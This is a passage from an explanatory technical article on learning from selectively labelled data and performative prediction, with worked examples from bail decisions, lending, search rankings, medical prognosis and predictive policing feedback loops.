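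The method allows judges to disagree about which defendants are riskiest, but it requires that they affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. If lenient judges also tended to order closer supervision, for instance, that supervision might reduce misconduct among the defendants they release, and the extrapolated rate would be too low.

### Learning from several decision-makers

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) shows more generally when differences between decision-makers are enough to train a model. The paper treats the assignment of a decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome, so researchers can use it much like an experiment.

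In the notation used earlier, *O* equals 1 if a case is released and its outcome observed, and *Y* equals 1 for a failure. *Z* is the decision-maker. Under certain conditions, the chance of failure for people with features x is

P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(O · Y, Z | x) / Cov(O, Z | x)

Here Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With only two judges, the formula reduces to the difference between the judges in the share of all their cases that end in an observed failure, divided by the difference in their release rates.

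The two judges in the contraction example show what can go wrong. For simplicity, we assume all their defendants have the same file. Observed failures are 18% of the lenient judge's cases and 10.5% of the strict judge's, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Their release rates differ by 20 points, so dividing 7.5 by 20 gives an estimated failure rate of 37.5% for everyone.

That answer is impossible. The lenient judge detained 100 people, and 180 of those released failed. Even if all 100 detainees would have failed, the total would be 280 out of 1,000, or 28%.

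The formula went wrong because it requires a condition beyond random assignment. Among people with the same recorded features, how much a different judge would change someone's chance of release must be unrelated to that person's risk. In practice, judges may all release the safest defendants and disagree mainly about riskier ones. The calculation then reflects the people they disagree about, who in this example fail more often than the average defendant. Chen and colleagues prove that, given their other assumptions, the formula is correct if and only if this condition holds, and they describe the condition as overly strong.

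### Ranges instead of single estimates

When the data can't determine a single answer, they can still rule many answers out. *Partial identification* means working out the full range of values that fit both the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose an organisation observes outcomes for 70% of its cases, and 10% of those fail. Let q be the unknown failure rate in the other 30%. Then

overall failure rate = 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × q

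The overall rate is 7% if none of the unobserved cases would fail (q = 0) and 37% if all of them would (q = 1), so it must lie within that range, whatever the reasons for the missing outcomes. The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of outcomes are missing, and having ten times as many cases would not narrow it if the same share were missing.

Comparing several decision-makers can narrow the range. If a court assigns cases at random, every judge's caseload should have the same underlying failure rate, apart from chance differences. The lenient judge's records imply a rate between 18% and 28%. The strict judge's records imply a rate between 10.5% and 40.5%, which doesn't narrow the range further. If a third judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 200 of those released fail, that judge's records imply a rate between 20% and 40%. Together, the three judges' records narrow the range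 to between 20% and 28%. The third judge's records raise the lower bound because that judge was bad at spotting risky defendants and released more of them, which revealed how they behave.

A developer can also train a model when the chance of failure can only be narrowed to a range. Chen and colleagues choose the classifier whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose the chance of failure for some type of defendant lies between 40% and 90%. If the model predicts no failure and the true chance is 90%, it will make 80 more mistakes per 100 people than the best prediction would. If it predicts failure and the true chance is 40%, it will make only 20 more. The method therefore predicts failure. It treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which a court may not accept, since wrongly predicting failure can jail people who would have returned to court.

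### How different would the missing cases have to be?

Assuming nothing about the missing cases often gives a range too wide to use. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lets the analyst limit how far the failure rate of unobserved cases may differ from that of observed cases with the same features. In the example above, the analyst might assume that unobserved cases fail one to three times as often as observed ones. Then q lies between 10% and 30%, and the overall rate between 10% and 16%.

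The limits can come from several sources, including random assignment of decision-makers and a related outcome that the organisation can observe for everyone, such as whether a refused applicant defaulted on credit from another lender. Without such evidence, the limits are a matter of judgement, but the analyst at least has to state them. Rambachan and colleagues also show that contraction produces one value from the range of possible values, as in the example of the model that might have had between 85 and 105 failures.

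The analyst can also ask how much the unobserved cases would have to differ from the observed ones to overturn a conclusion. If an organisation can tolerate an overall failure rate of 13%, the conclusion that the rate is tolerable holds as long as q is no more than 20%, which is twice the failure rate of observed cases. Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold the *breakdown* level. People who know the business can then discuss whether a difference that large is plausible.

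The researchers applied these methods to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Changing the assumptions about unfunded applicants substantially changed which people the models rated as low or high risk, enough to affect who might get credit. When the researchers ignored unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants, an existing credit score looked more accurate for higher-income people than for lower-income people. They then calculated how large the unrecorded differences would have to be for this accuracy gap to disappear across all applicants.

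The difference between two models' error rates can be known even when neither error rate is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 loan applicants have unknown outcomes, and two lending rules, A and B, would both refuse all 300. Among the other 700 applicants, rule A makes 100 mistakes and rule B makes 80. Rule A's total is therefore between 100 and 400, and rule B's is between 80 and 380. Although these ranges overlap almost completely, rule B always makes 20 fewer mistakes than rule A, because both rules make the same mistakes on the 300.

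In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use the same principle to study trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They ask whether a current algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier*. An algorithm is on this frontier if no alternative would improve accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness between them, without making one of the other measures worse. The missing outcomes affect both the algorithm's position and the frontier, so the researchers have to make the same assumption about those outcomes when calculating each.

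If labels are missing at random and overlap holds, the data determine a single frontier. Liu and colleagues also have a result that makes no assumptions about why outcomes are missing. It applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means making favourable decisions at similar rates in both groups. In some cases, the data show that the current algorithm can't be on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes are. The researchers can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

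This could matter in court because US employment law can prohibit a selection procedure that disproportionately harms a protected group if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. As of October 2026, Liu and colleagues were still developing software and real-world applications, so it is unclear how often actual records would contain enough information to identify a better algorithm.

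## Predictions that change what they predict

Comparing judges can reveal outcomes that earlier decisions hid, but it assumes that defendants would have behaved the same way whoever released them. Predictions often change how people behave. An election forecast can lead more supporters of the expected winner to vote, and a traffic app that recommends a quiet road can make that road congested.

Economists worried about forecasts changing outcomes long before machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can in principle account for this reaction. Suppose a candidate's vote share will be 40% plus a fifth of the forecast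 share. A forecast of 40% is wrong because the candidate then gets 48%, but a forecast of 50% comes true. Some forecast will come true as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this idea into machine learning in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once an organisation deploys that model. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. The *performative risk* is the average loss after deployment:

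PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula because it both makes the predictions and shapes the cases. Ordinary training leaves out the model's effect on the cases and finds the parameters that best fit the data the current model produced. *Repeated retraining* deploys the newly fitted model, collects new data and fits again.

A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the resulting data.

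Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θX. With figures chosen for this example, the true chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so the coin is biased even without the prediction, and the prediction adds to that bias. The table shows what happens when X is +1.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance after deployment | Average squared error |
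|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores X | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the predictions are correct. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads but has a lower average error, because overstating it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

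Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error *learning* and *steering*. Steering can harm the people involved. For example, a lender could make its predictions more accurate by charging some borrowers so much that they almost certainly default.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, the developer collects data under the current model and sees whether any other model fits the data better. Checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond if a different model were deployed, which those data don't show.

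### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if people's responses are weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between data sets is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance by which cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
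- The *smoothness* β limits how much a change in a case can alter the slope of the loss with respect to θ.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upwards as θ moves. A larger γ means a more sharply defined best model.

Take two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβd. Since the slope changes by at least γ for each unit that θ moves, the best-fitting model can shift by at most εβd/γ. If G(θ) is the result of retraining on data from D(θ), then

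distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′

When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so every starting point leads to the same stable model. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to that model to less than a thousandth of its initial value. If the ratio is 0.9, the same reduction takes up to 66 rounds. With limited data, the retrained model gets close to the stable model but keeps shifting slightly because of sampling noise.

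The condition is easier to meet if the model causes only part of the change in the data. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the ratio becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ, where α is the weight of outside causes. At α = 0.5, the original ratio, εβ/γ, only has to be below 2. However, outside causes can also change which model is stable, so the model that retraining moves toward may keep changing.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. To show why strong convexity matters, Perdomo and colleagues use the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. If the current model is θ = 1, then y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes y negative, so the next round returns to θ = 1. Retraining keeps alternating between the two models however small ε is, because the loss is linear in θ and so is always lowest at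 one end of the range.

Without smoothness, a tiny change in the data can alter the slope sharply and move the best model a long way. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, the data may respond so strongly that each round moves the model further from the stable point.

Responses that jump are worse still, because no finite ε exists for them. For example, a hospital might treat everyone if the predicted risk of an illness is at least 50%. If treatment always prevents the illness and everyone untreated falls ill, then nobody falls ill when the model predicts 100%. Retraining on those records gives a prediction of 0%, so the hospital treats nobody, everyone falls ill, and the next model predicts 100% again. This is a version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues in which no stable model exists. Every retrained model is as wrong as possible, with a squared error of 1, while a constant prediction of 50% would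 have an error of 0.25.

Thresholds like this are common in medicine and education, which is why Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumed limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard when responses are strong, even if they are continuous. Researchers believe PPAD-hard problems have no efficient general solution.

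Farina and Perdomo get around this by choosing at random between several models. In the example, the hospital could flip a coin each day to choose between a model that predicts 50% and one that predicts 49.9%. Everyone would then fall ill on about half of the days and nobody on the rest. Over all the days, no single prediction would fit noticeably better than this mixture, so retraining would gain almost nothing.

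Their algorithm finds such mixtures for any convex loss, however people respond. With earlier methods, the number of deployments grew as a power of the required precision. With the new algorithm, each tenfold gain in precision adds a roughly fixed number of deployments, proportional to the number of parameters. That is useful for a company that can update its model only a few dozen times a year, though a model with millions of parameters would still need far too many deployments.

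### Why a stable model can be the worst choice

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how quickly the loss changes as the cases change. If L is large, the two models can be far apart and still be within this limit.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem where retraining converges to the worst possible model. In a version with simple numbers, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and deploying θ sets z to 0.8θ in every case. Both β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.8, so the ratio is 0.8 and the convergence theorem applies.

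Suppose the current model is θ = 5. Deploying it produces cases with z = 4, and the best fit to those is θ = 4. Deploying that model moves the cases to z = 3.2, so the next model is θ = 3.2, and θ keeps shrinking towards zero. The loss after deployment is −0.3θ², where lower is better, so it rises from −7.5 to −4.8 to about −3.1 and approaches 0, its highest possible value. Each new model therefore does worse once deployed, even though it fits the existing data better than the previous model did.

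If θ can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the optimal models are at the two ends, with a loss of −30. The limit from Perdomo and colleagues is 16 here, which rules out no models in this range because the stable model is only 10 away from either end.

The same thing happens in this problem whenever εβ/γ is between 0.5 and 1. Miller and colleagues built the problem to show what the theorem allows, so it isn't evidence of how often real systems behave this way. They also prove that when the ratio is below 0.5 and a further condition on how the data respond is met, the performative risk has a single lowest point that a developer can search for. One way to find it is to estimate how people respond to different models and choose a model that accounts for that response. Retraining alone never does this, because it treats the latest data as fixed.

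### How much ranking changes what people click

The convergence theorem assumes that predictions have small enough effects, which has to be checked by measurement. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect of search rankings on clicks, using a browser extension that changed Google and Bing results pages before they appeared. For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements or shopping boxes. This delayed the page by about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice.

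Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, almost all of them on Google. Google's top result got 43% of clicks when it stayed in first place and 24% when it was moved down one place. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half of its clicks. Because the order was random, differences between the searches can't explain these gaps. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, but the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the UK.

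The effect is smaller in absolute terms for advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) uses results from an observational study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average.

In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the result in first place got the most clicks. Each order was therefore close to performatively stable, and a search engine that ranked results by clicks would tend to keep whichever order it had. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there, which suggests that users also responded to relevance.

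### Retraining towards a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when outcomes depend partly on the model and partly on something the model can't influence. For cases with features x,

average outcome = a · f\*(x) + b · f(x)

Here f(x) is the deployed prediction, and f\*(x) is the *stable signal*, a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. The number a is the strength of the signal and b is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt writes b as β, but it is not the smoothness β of the convergence theorem.)

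Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal might be a video's quality. The platform displays videos with high predicted watch times more prominently, which increases the time people spend watching them.

Retraining minimizes the squared error plus an optional penalty, δ · f(x)², which discourages large predictions. The new prediction is then

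f_new(x) = (a · f\*(x) + b · f_old(x)) / (1 + δ)

Suppose a = 1 and a video's quality alone would lead people to watch for 10 minutes. The table shows the predicted minutes, starting from zero.

| Round | b = 0.5, no penalty | b = 1.2, no penalty | b = 1.2, penalty δ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 | 4.5 |
| Eventually | 20.0 | No limit | 4.5 |

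With b = 0.5, retraining settles at 2f\*. The final prediction is accurate, because people do watch for 20 minutes, but the prediction causes half of that viewing. A developer who checked the model after deployment would find no error and could easily conclude that the video was twice as good as it is.

With b = 1.2, each prediction raises watch time by more than its own size, so the predictions keep growing. A penalty of 2.4 stops this, and retraining settles near 0.45f\*. The forecasts are poor, since the model predicts 4.5 minutes and people watch for about 15.5. But if the feedback is equally strong for all videos, the model still ranks them correctly, because a video with half the quality gets half the prediction.

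More generally, retraining converges when b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and it settles at a · f\*/(1 + δ − b). A negative b describes predictions that tend to be self-defeating, like the traffic app's. With b = −0.5 and no penalty, retraining swings above and below its final value before settling at two-thirds of f\*.

Like strong convexity in the earlier theorem, the penalty increases the curvature of the loss, which reduces the ratio from b to b/(1 + δ). Hardt adds a description of where retraining ends up and a proof that the result still holds when deployment changes which cases appear.

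### Why the mix of cases can change

Suppose long videos go from 10% of views to 1% because the platform stops promoting them. A model that can fit each kind of video separately still learns the average watch time of long videos from the remaining views. Long videos count for less in the total loss, but the best prediction for them stays the same. In Hardt's proof, a change in the mix multiplies the loss for each kind of case by a positive weight, which doesn't change the prediction that minimizes that loss.

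This argument requires *common support*, which means that every kind of case continues to appear. If the platform stops showing long videos, their weight is zero, and every prediction for them fits the data equally well, so retraining can't correct a mistaken one. Common support is close to the overlap condition for selective labels, which a lender can violate if it records repayment only for accepted applicants.

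The proof also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match the true average for every kind of case. In practice, the average for a kind of video with only a few views will be noisy. And if the model has to use one formula for short and long videos that follow different patterns, a change in the mix changes the best fit, because the formula will match the more common kind more closely.

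Feedback that differs between cases can also make the ranking wrong. Suppose one video has a signal of 10 minutes and b = 0.5, while another has a signal of 8 minutes and b = 0.7, perhaps because its thumbnail benefits more from a prominent position. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 20 and about 27 minutes, so the worse video ranks first. With a penalty of 2.4, they settle at about 3.4 and 3.0 minutes, and the better video ranks first. A large penalty reduces the effect of differences in feedback, but it can't guarantee the right order if those differences are large.

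Hardt shows that a developer who knows the feedback is constant can measure it from two rounds of retraining. In the example with b = 0.5, the prediction rises by 5 minutes and then by 2.5, and dividing the second change by the first gives b. Subtracting half of the earlier prediction from the later one (15 − 5) recovers the 10-minute signal. The calculation fails if viewers' tastes change between rounds.

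### Does retraining amplify a model's mistakes?

Hardt argues that the effect of a model's initial mistake fades with each round, as long as there is a stable signal and the penalty is large enough. This answers a common fear that feedback loops will amplify whatever a model already does. For example, if a platform wrongly rates a video highly and promotes it, people watch it more, and the new data seem to confirm the rating. But even if the outcome is only 10% quality and 90% the model's own influence (a = 0.1 and b = 0.9), an initial error shrinks by a tenth each round without any penalty. After 22 rounds it is about a tenth of its original size, and the predictions approach f\*.

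The search experiment shows why this may not apply to a real ranking. Hardt's main result assumes that feedback is proportional to the prediction, but clicks depend on position, which changes in discrete steps. Suppose result A would get 30 clicks on its merits and result B would get 25, and first place adds 15 more. If B starts in first place, it gets 40 clicks to A's 30, so a ranking based on clicks keeps B first indefinitely. Hardt extends the theory to some non-linear responses, but only when the loss function is suited to the response.

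Retraining removes the influence of the original model, but not a prejudice that people would have had anyway. If viewers avoid videos by a certain group of presenters regardless of what the platform recommends, that preference is part of the stable signal f\*, and retraining will converge towards it. Even under Hardt's assumptions, some amplification can remain, as when the predictions settle at twice the signal.

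A related fear is that language models will deteriorate as they train on earlier models' output. In Hardt's analysis, a fixed share of fresh human text prevents this. If each training set is 10% fresh text and 90% output from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by 10% a round, and halves in about seven rounds. The gap shrinks much more slowly if developers keep all the old data. If each round adds text in the same proportions to a growing pool, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results again assume unlimited data, so they ignore the rare phrases that a finite sample of model output might miss.

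### Medical predictions that come true and do harm

In medicine, a model can rank patients well after deployment because it has harmed some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

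The following figures are invented, with 100 patients in each group and a treatment that doesn't affect survival for slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only this score would think the deployment had gone well. Conversely, if a model helps doctors identify high-risk patients and treat them successfully, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUROC falls.

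Checking whether predicted probabilities match outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after deployment, using it either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. These results cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUROC.

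A harmful rule can also stay in use after the facts that justified it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that rules out ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

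Evidence about real patients comes mainly from doctors' own predictions. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues studied 1,431 patients who died in hospital after doctors restarted their hearts. In 867 cases, doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have treated some of them less aggressively for similar reasons. As in the study by Shen and colleagues, experts (38 in all) estimated each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

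In 913 cases (63.8%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 227 (15.9%) all of them did. With a threshold of 10%, the figures fall to 203 cases (14.2%) and 18 (1.3%). The experts knew that the patients had died, and nobody can check their estimates, so the study shows only how often a pessimistic prediction might have caused a death.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that this uncertainty also holds back research, because researchers who struggle to tell avoidable deaths from unavoidable ones will find it hard to improve the tests behind the prognosis. For a new prediction model, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

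## Retraining on accepted cases only

The convergence results for repeated retraining assume that the developer sees every outcome after each deployment. A lender that retrains on accepted cases only can correct the mistake of approving applicants who default, but not the mistake of rejecting applicants who would have repaid, because it never observes their outcomes.

Suppose a lender accepts any group of applicants with a predicted repayment rate of at least 80%. Its model predicts 90% for a group whose true rate is 60%, so the lender accepts them. When 40 in every 100 default, the next model lowers its prediction. For another group, the model predicts 60% when the true rate is 90%. The lender refuses them all, so it gets no repayment records that would correct the prediction. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) call wrong acceptances self-correcting and wrong rejections self-fulfilling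 in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*. The cost of a wrong rejection grows with every round, but the lender's accounts don't record it.

This can happen even if the first model is unbiased. Suppose a lender starts by making 10 loans to each of 100 groups that would all repay at 90%. By chance, about seven of the groups will have three or more defaults. If the lender judges each group on its own record, it permanently stops lending to those seven, and later runs of bad luck can exclude a few more. A group with a poor true rate and a lucky start keeps getting loans until its defaults show up. After many rounds of retraining, the remaining mistakes are therefore mostly wrong rejections.

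### A counterexample with a fixed population

Valdrighi and colleagues construct a case with only two kinds of applicant to show how far wrong retraining on accepted cases only can go. One feature, x, is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%, and everyone would repay. The model has a single parameter, θ, which can range from 0 to some maximum. It gives each applicant a score of θx, converts the score to a predicted chance of repayment with the logistic function, and accepts anyone whose chance is at least 50% (a score of at least 0).

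The table uses a maximum of 3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| θ | Predicted repayment, x = 1 | Predicted repayment, x = −1 | Share accepted | Loss on accepted applicants | Loss on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 2.75 |

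If the lender has every applicant's outcome on record, the best choice is θ = 0. This model is mediocre because a single parameter can't give both kinds of applicant a high score, but it accepts everyone. If the lender starts at θ = 0.1, it refuses the 90% of applicants with x = −1. Its records then contain only people with x = 1, all of whom repaid, and the best fit to those records is the largest θ available, which is 3. The model reaches that value after one round of retraining and stays there.

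Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so the sensitivity ε in the convergence theorem is zero. Retraining with full outcomes would therefore reach θ = 0 in one round. Retraining on accepted cases also converges, but to the worst model in the range, and that model would pass a stability check on the latest records.

A more flexible model might have the same problem. If the score were b + θx, training on the accepted records would raise b + θ, the score of applicants with x = 1, but those records would contain no information about b − θ, the score of everyone else.

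### Allowing for the worst among refused applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose *robust retraining*, which uses real outcomes for accepted applicants and a cautious substitute for refused ones. As in partial identification, the lender starts with a range for each refused applicant's chance of repayment, from l to u. The expected loss changes in a straight line as that chance changes, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. The researchers replace the strict maximum with a smooth formula that is never below it:

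worst-case loss = ℓ₀ + log(exp(l · Δ) + exp(u · Δ))

Here ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant would default, and Δ is the change in loss if the applicant would repay instead. Training on this formula has much the same effect as labelling each refused applicant with a probability inside the range, slightly closer to 50% than the midpoint is. For applicants with a range of 10% to 30%, a flexible model would predict about 21%. If the lender knows nothing and uses 0% to 100%, the model would predict 50%.

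In the counterexample, even that uninformative range makes retraining settle at a θ of about 0.1 instead of 3, close to the full-outcome answer of 0. But the predicted chance for the 90% is then 47%, just under the threshold, so the lender still wrongly refuses all of them.

Earlier loans can narrow the ranges if the lender assumes a limit on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. Suppose it can change by at most 1 percentage point for each point of credit score, and people with a score of 600 repay at 80%. The repayment rate must then be between 70% and 90% for refused applicants with a score of 590, and between 40% and 100% for those with a score of 560. The lender can use accepted applicants from any earlier round and keep the tightest limits they imply, so loans approved by a lenient early model remain useful after a stricter one replaces it.

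Let κ be the largest gap between the robust and full-outcome models that one round of retraining can produce from the same starting point. If the ratio εβ/γ from the convergence theorem is below 1, robust retraining is guaranteed to eventually stay within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the full-outcome stable model. This bound is 2κ when the ratio is 0.5 and 10κ when it is 0.9, so missing labels can move the model further from the full-outcome stable model when people respond strongly to it. Robust retraining isn't guaranteed to settle on a single model.

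### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues test the method in a simulation based on US credit scores. They run it with 10 random seeds, each for 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 50%. Deployment also changes applicants' credit scores, which rise if their true chance of repayment is above 50% and fall if it is below. The change is larger for people with a higher predicted chance. Training penalizes the model for giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

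The benchmark is a lender that sees every outcome and retrains until it reaches a stable model. After 400 rounds, robust retraining was 0.212 away from that model's parameters, closer than any of the four alternatives:

- Retraining on the latest accepted cases ended up farther away.
- Pooling accepted cases from the last three rounds made almost no difference, because the extra records came from much the same kinds of people.
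- An expectation-maximization method, which repeatedly fills in missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, also ended up farther away. When the researchers made applicants respond more strongly, however, it matched the benchmark's loss.
- A doubly robust estimator, which combines predicted outcomes with propensity weights, diverged.

The doubly robust method requires overlap, which a fixed threshold rules out, so the researchers used the model's predicted chance of repayment in place of the propensity. Suppose the outcome model predicts 70% repayment for some accepted applicants who actually repay at 60%, and the substitute propensity is 0.6. The prediction is 10 points too high, but the method divides that error by 0.6 and subtracts 17 points, leaving 53%. The lender had accepted all of these applicants, so the propensity should have been 1 and the correction 10 points. The failure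 is evidence against using this estimator with a fixed threshold, but it is little evidence of how the estimator performs when acceptance is partly random.

Robust retraining had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave it the true smoothness constant, 0.15, which limits how fast repayment can change between similar applicants. A real lender could not work out this constant from accepted cases. If two populations repaid identically above the threshold, but repayment fell gradually below it in one and sharply in the other, the lender would have the same records for both.

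The method was fairly robust to wrong constants. A constant 50% too high increased the distance from 0.212 to 0.282. One 50% too low reduced it to 0.159 because the ranges became narrower. However, when the constant is too low, the ranges can exclude the truth and the guarantee no longer applies. The loss after deployment was 0.336 in every case.

The researchers also estimated a cautious upper limit for the constant by accepting 2,000 simulated applicants at random. The estimate was 0.287, nearly twice the true value, and the distance rose to 0.363. This was still closer than the alternatives, and the loss rose by only 0.001. But a lender that accepts 2,000 people at random collects some of the outcomes the method was meant to do without. The lender can instead ask experts for a limit, which can be generous as long as it is not too low.

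### When crime records follow police patrols

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to suggest where to patrol. Police discover some crimes only because they are patrolling nearby, so their patrols affect the records used to plan later patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls.

The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The chance of discovering a crime on a visit is the area's true crime rate, λ_A or λ_B, so the officer's observations are accurate. The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

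If the two areas have the same crime rate, patrols should end up evenly divided. Instead, A's share of patrols settles at a random value from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's long-run share will probably be between 50% and 70%, with an average of 60%. The officer never learns that the areas have the same crime rate, but would by tossing a coin to choose where to patrol.

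If the crime rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. With n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the chance that the next new ball is red is

n_A · λ_A / (n_A · λ_A + n_B · λ_B)

This formula multiplies each area's count by its crime rate because the count determines how likely the officer is to go there and the rate determines how likely the officer is to find crime. Suppose A's rate is 10%, B's is 11%, and the counts are equal. The next ball added has a 47.6% chance of being red, which would be the right share of patrols for A. But as A's share of the balls falls below half, its share of patrols falls too, which further reduces the chance of adding another red ball. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

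B can take a very long time to get nearly all the patrols. In this urn, A's count grows roughly as B's count to the power of 10/11. If the counts start out equal and large, B's must grow about 30-billion-fold before B gets 90% of the patrols. The shift is much faster when the rates differ more. It is also much faster when the software gives little weight to old records, because the early, balanced records then have little effect.

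Simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, included this kind of forgetting by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The two regions with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first region should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation converged on sending every patrol there.

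Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop, because residents can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. When reports are accurate and count as much as crimes that patrols discover, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland region about 60% of patrols, which is above the correct share of 56.7% but far below 100%.

The proposed correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit an area. Suppose police spend 900 days in A and 100 in B, and discover crimes on 10% of days in each. They record 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. If they discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, they keep nine from each, which correctly shows equal crime rates. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the right division of patrols. The same filter worked with the model behind PredPol, a commercial system, without changes to the model, although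 its predictions remained noisy.

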